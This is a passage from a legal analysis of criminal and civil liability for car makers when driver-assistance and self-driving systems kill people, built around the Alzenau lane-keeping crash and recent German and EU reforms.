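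Ignorance would not necessarily protect the managers. According to Mirwaldt and colleagues, a manufacturer must set up an organisation to actively collect and evaluate information about its products in use, and lawyers assume that this duty covers driver aids. A company that never heard of a fatal crash because it wasn't looking may already have breached that duty. Because Hilgendorf made the Alzenau crash well known among German lawyers, other makers of similar assistants would also struggle to claim they didn't know of the danger.

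The manufacturer's first option was to warn its customers. The BGH requires a warning as soon as there is a serious suspicion that a product may damage people's health, and one crash that killed two people, with a plausible mechanism, probably meets that threshold. But a warning would achieve little here. The court requires warnings so that users can decide whether to accept a danger and how to counter it. A driver with epilepsy might switch the assistant off, but one who has never been ill would probably leave it on, and the cyclist would never receive the warning. A prosecutor who relied only on the missing warning would struggle to prove that a warning would have saved her.

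A software update would have been more useful, if it could have made the assistant brake or disengage when the driver stopped steering. Whether a manufacturer must repair old products free of charge is disputed. In a case about care beds, the BGH (2008) held that a manufacturer had done enough by fully informing the care insurance funds about the danger and how to remove it, because the funds had to protect the patients. No comparable institution has to protect the pedestrians endangered by a manufacturer's cars, which is a good reason to require more of the car maker. Universität Würzburg notes that lawyers do consider a duty to repair where nothing else would effectively avert the danger.

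The position is clearer for new cars. The letter from Würzburg states that a manufacturer must in any case correct a known fault before it delivers more systems, which may mean halting sales until the fix is ready. If the car in the second crash left the factory after the report arrived, the prosecutor can charge the managers with an act, namely selling a car they knew was dangerous.

If the car was already on the road, the charge is that the managers failed to recall it. An omission is punishable only if the person had a legal duty to prevent the harm, and the prosecutor must also show that a recall would almost certainly have reached this car in time. Eighteen months is probably long enough for that. In 1990, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) largely upheld the convictions of managers for failing to recall a leather spray after customers had reported serious breathing problems.

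Hilgendorf even considers intent conceivable when a company keeps selling a product it knows to be dangerous, or fails to recall it. For the lane-keeping assistant this seems far-fetched, unless the managers had been willing to accept further deaths. Most would have hoped that such an unusual crash would not happen again, which points to negligence.

The managers would still have a serious defence, because a prosecutor had looked at the first crash and found the design socially adequate. That finding would not clear them, but it would make their inaction easier to understand, particularly if the prosecutor had given them reasons.

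Their other defence is that a manufacturer can know about a danger without having a remedy for it. If the only available update would have caused more deaths than it prevented, a manufacturer that had investigated and recorded this would have a strong case. A manager who had merely filed the report away would have breached the duty to investigate. But if an expert could not rule out that a proper investigation would have led to the same design, a court would have to acquit that manager of negligent homicide too.

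## The same stroke in a car that drives itself

In Alzenau, nobody was attending to the moving car because the driver had suffered a stroke, but in a car that drives itself, such inattention is normal and lawful. Lawyers can therefore learn something about far more capable machines from a simple steering aid from 2012. In both cases a machine steers, no human corrects it in time, and a prosecutor looking for a culprit is left with the people who built it.

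The law expected the driver in Alzenau to supervise the lane assistant, so its makers could argue that they had designed it for a conscious driver. The makers of a self-driving car cannot argue this, which weakens their defence. But modern driving systems learn much of their behaviour from examples, whereas the assistant followed a rule that an engineer had written. Nobody may have specified the action that kills someone, and this unpredictability might strengthen the manufacturer's defence.

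### The 2017 and 2021 reforms

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow what German lawyers call automated driving, where the car drives itself while a driver stays available. It amended the act again in 2021 to allow what they call autonomous driving, where the car has no driver.

| Mode | Who drives | What the person in the car must do | If that person has a stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
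| Assisted (the Alzenau car) | The driver, with help | Watch the road and the system constantly | A simple lane-keeping assistant need not stop the car |
| Automated (2017) | The system, until the driver takes over | Stay alert enough to take over | The car must warn the driver and then stop |
| Autonomous (2021) | The system | Nothing | The driving does not change |

Under the 2017 reform, whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver. He may read while the car drives, but he must take over without delay when the system prompts him or when it is obviously no longer working properly. The Act does not define how alert he has to be, and Tauschhuber told the Goethe-Institut that the courts will have to decide. A driver who climbs into the back seat to sleep clearly breaches his duty, but one who fails to respond because of an unforeseeable stroke does not.

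Tauschhuber also warns that using such a system does not automatically excuse the user. In his example, a parking assistant with dirty sensors injures a child. The driver might say that the device was designed to park without his attention, but a careful driver would have expected sensors to get dirty and children to play in car parks.

The system must obey traffic rules, let the driver override it at any time, and warn him early enough when he has to take over. The technical rules are more specific than the Act about what happens if he does not react. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically and requires them to monitor the driver. If the car detects too few signs of activity, such as blinking or head movements, for 30 seconds, it must warn him, and at most 15 seconds later it must ask him to take over. If he still does not respond, it must brake to a standstill,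 starting no sooner than ten seconds after that request.

A car could therefore drive on for about 55 seconds after a stroke before it began to brake, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h. That is further than the car in Alzenau travelled, but this car would be steering, braking when needed and keeping its distance all the way.

The 2021 reform replaces the driver with a "technical supervisor", a person outside the car who can switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre. If the car cannot continue without breaking traffic rules, it must stop at the safest possible place and turn on its hazard lights. The car may operate only in areas the authorities have approved.

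Under both reforms, the manufacturer must declare that the car meets the statutory requirements. For autonomous cars, it must also carry out a risk assessment, show the authorities that the electronics are secure against attack, and train the people who will operate the car. *Regulating driving automation in the European Union* (Gless and Ligeti, 2024) explains that EU law also requires the manufacturer, after the sale, to collect data on safety-relevant incidents, report them, and update or recall the cars where necessary. A prosecutor investigating an autonomous car today could therefore ask for a written risk assessment, a kind of document missing from the public record of the Alzenau crash.

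### The stroke on the motorway

An automated car could not lawfully repeat the Alzenau crash exactly. According to Gless and Ligeti, such systems may operate only on motorways closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so the car would have had to hand back control or stop well before the town. An autonomous shuttle might drive through Alzenau, but a man who had a stroke in it would be a passenger, so his illness would not affect the steering.

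A realistic variant therefore begins on a motorway, where a man has a stroke while lawfully reading as his car drives itself. If the car warns him, gets no response and stops without hurting anyone, it has done what the car in Alzenau could not do. But it might stop in its lane at night, and a motorcyclist might ride into it and die. Or, before asking the man to take over, it might fail to recognise a mother and child standing next to a broken-down car and kill them.

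The motorcyclist's death is the closer parallel to the Aschaffenburg case, because in both a safety function worked as intended and killed somebody outside the car. Causation would be easier to prove than in Alzenau, because the 2017 reform requires the car to store the time and place of every change of control and every request to take over. A court would not have to guess whether the driver or the system was driving. Foreseeability is also easy to prove, since anyone who designs a car to stop on a motorway knows that another vehicle may hit it.

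The case would depend on the duty of care, and in particular on whether a system that could reach the hard shoulder was ready for series production at a reasonable cost. If one was, the manufacturer could not rely solely on a regulation that tolerates a stop in the lane, because compliance with technical rules is only evidence of care. If not, the remaining danger would probably be a permitted risk, since a car that keeps driving indefinitely with no driver available is likely to be more dangerous than one that stops.

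The stroke no longer matters in the case of the mother and child at the roadside, because the car would have hit them even if the man had been healthy and reading his book, as the law allowed. He has probably committed no offence either way, so investigators would turn straight to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can also no longer argue that a system under constant supervision needs fewer safeguards. Its duty of care now covers what a careful driver would have done, such as noticing people at the roadside, slowing down and moving over.

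Neither variant is a philosophical dilemma, in which a car must hit one person or another and its programmers have to decide whom. Hilgendorf's lectures list that problem separately. The assistant in Alzenau did not choose between victims, because it detected lane markings and not people, and the car could probably have stopped in the bushes without killing anyone. For dilemmas, the 2021 reform requires the system to put human life above other interests and forbids it to rank people by personal characteristics such as age. Tauschhuber adds that the system should not weigh one life against a hundred either. These rules would not have helped the family in Alzenau, whose deaths raise the question of how carefully engineers must design a machine when a harmless outcome is available.

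### Permitted risk and systems that learn

Hilgendorf believes permitted risk can structure and limit liability for autonomous systems just as it does for lane-keeping assistants. A court would check the same conditions, and if the manufacturer had met them, nobody would be negligent for the harm that still occurred.

He does not intend the doctrine to be lenient on new technology. In his view, makers of innovative systems have to follow the evolving state of science and technology, not just the accepted rules of the trade, which hardly exist yet. In 2014 he argued that the duty of care would be considerably higher until self-driving systems stopped making basic errors.

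The doctrine is difficult to apply here because it was developed for dangers people understood. The makers of an airbag know roughly how it can injure someone. The engineers of a learning system choose the training data and the goal, but they do not specify what the car should do in each situation, and they may not be able to explain afterwards why it did not recognise a child. Tauschhuber concludes that the system's mistakes are not foreseeable, since nobody can know when one will occur.

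That conclusion is premature in criminal law, where it is usually enough that the final outcome was foreseeable. Engineers know that a driving system may fail to detect a pedestrian, even if nobody can predict which one. If ignorance of the details were an excuse, manufacturers would have a better defence the less they understood their products. But if selling an unpredictable system were always negligent, it would be practically impossible to sell learning systems, even though parliament has allowed autonomous driving.

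Unpredictability therefore mainly affects what a careful manufacturer has to do. The manufacturer cannot check every possible action in advance, but it can measure how often the system fails, restrict where the car drives and build in a safe way to stop. EU rules for autonomous cars follow this approach. Gless and Ligeti report that the manufacturer must define an acceptable level of risk in advance, using accident data and the performance of careful human drivers where possible. It must also show that the car is free of unreasonable risks.

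A manufacturer will usually start selling self-driving cars before it knows their true death rate. Suppose careful drivers cause one death per 500 million kilometres. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its system is no worse, a manufacturer would need about 1.5 billion kilometres without a death. The EU rules that Gless and Ligeti describe allowed only 1,500 autonomous vehicles per model per year. If each drove 50,000 kilometres a year, one year's quota of cars would take 20 years to cover that distance. Simulations and near misses provide faster evidence, but they usually leave the true rate uncertain when sales begin. A small fleet and close monitoring are therefore a large part of what makes the risk permissible.

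Kızılırmak doubts that permitted risk should cover everything a learning system might do. For a self-driving car, causing a crash by changing lanes wrongly is a typical risk, while hacking into another computer system is an atypical one. Telling the two apart takes experience, which Kızılırmak argues does not yet exist for AI. A simultaneous failure of many self-driving cars could paralyse a city. Kızılırmak thinks that treating such dangers as permitted merely because the manufacturer had been careful would leave no real limit on the risks manufacturers may create.

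Kızılırmak supports this with a comparison to sport. Footballers accept the usual injuries of the game as long as everyone roughly keeps to the rules, but severe or unusual harm may require their explicit consent. Pedestrians have not agreed to any comparable risk. Kızılırmak therefore wants permitted risk to be much narrower until people know more about these systems, especially where lives are at stake.

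This position would let a court convict an engineer because the harm was atypical, even if she had taken all the care the situation required. That would be punishment without fault. Atypical harm may also be unforeseeable, in which case there is no negligence and permitted risk is not needed to exclude it. Kızılırmak's argument works better as a demand for more care under uncertainty, where a manufacturer that does not know how its system can fail should put fewer cars on easier roads.

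Kızılırmak's example fits this reading. A self-driving bus fails to recognise a child getting off, and the door traps the child's hand. Kızılırmak thinks nobody should have to tolerate this just because self-driving vehicles prevent accidents elsewhere. Hilgendorf's condition leads to the same result without a special rule for atypical risks, because a sensor that stops a closing door is cheap and ordinary buses already have one.

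### The gap in criminal law

Gless and Ligeti think the larger problem is that criminal law is made for humans. As drivers hand over more of the driving, victims will less often have a criminal case, and a "responsibility gap" will open. The EU has harmonised the technical standards for self-driving cars but lets each member state decide whether to punish breaches with administrative or criminal penalties. Gless and Ligeti want the EU to add rules on criminal liability.

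Part of this gap comes from requiring fault. If nobody was careless, nobody can be punished, which has always been true when a careful driver kills a pedestrian who runs into the road. But the gap is a real problem when hundreds of engineers each make a small, defensible decision about a driving system and the company as a whole releases something that a careful company would have held back. German law cannot convict the company, and a prosecutor may be unable to prove that any one engineer was negligent.

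France has dealt with this more directly. A 2021 reform of its traffic law made manufacturers criminally liable for negligent deaths that occur while the system is properly in control, and French courts can convict companies. The prosecution must still prove fault, so manufacturers are not liable for every fatal error.

Some German writers would accept the gap. Kızılırmak reports the view that society should tolerate some impunity because the technology is so useful, and leave the rest to civil law. Fear of prosecution could make engineers reluctant to release a system that would save lives on balance. That is a good reason to tell them clearly and in advance what the law requires, but not to excuse a company that skipped a test it could easily have run. Kızılırmak accepts that rigid rules could hold back development, but does not think this would justify carelessness or unacceptable risks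 to bystanders.

### From fault to the manufacturer

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, does not change criminal law, but it largely bears out Tauschhuber's forecast that civil liability will shift from fault towards the manufacturer. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the German implementing act in October 2026 and that the new rules apply from 9 December.

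The government's bill, published by the Bundestag as *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The bill also changes the date as of which the court judges the product. As long as the manufacturer can supply updates, the product remains under its control, and the manufacturer can be liable for a missing safety update. The maker of a connected car could therefore no longer defend itself by showing that the car was safe enough when it left the factory.

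Victims would also find it easier to prove their case. If they can make their claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use. Victims may only have to show that a defect is probable if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A car that drives into people standing at the roadside would probably count as an obvious malfunction, but the assistant in Alzenau would not, because it worked as its makers intended. Under the new rules, the father could still have asked for the manufacturer's test records and argued that a product meant to prevent harm had failed to do so.

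This breaks with fault less than Tauschhuber's forecast might suggest. German product liability has been strict since 1989 in that the victim need not prove negligence, but it still requires a defect. Whether a design is defective depends partly on how safe people are entitled to expect it to be, which raises many of the same questions about reasonable design as negligence does. The Bundestag bill also keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have detected given the state of science and technology. A manufacturer might invoke it for a learning system's unexplained error, although the later cut-off date makes this harder for a car that still receives updates.

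The vehicle's keeper remains liable even when the manufacturer is liable too. The bill's explanatory notes describe an autonomous car that crashes because its navigation service fails. In that case, the car maker and the service provider are liable alongside the keeper and any driver. The victim can still claim from the keeper's motor insurer, which may try to recover the money from the two companies. The practical change may be small for the injured family, but the insurer has a stronger reason to investigate the design.

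The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The new product liability rules apply only to products that first reach the market from 9 December 2026. Cars sold before then stay under the 1989 act, so German courts will apply both laws for years.
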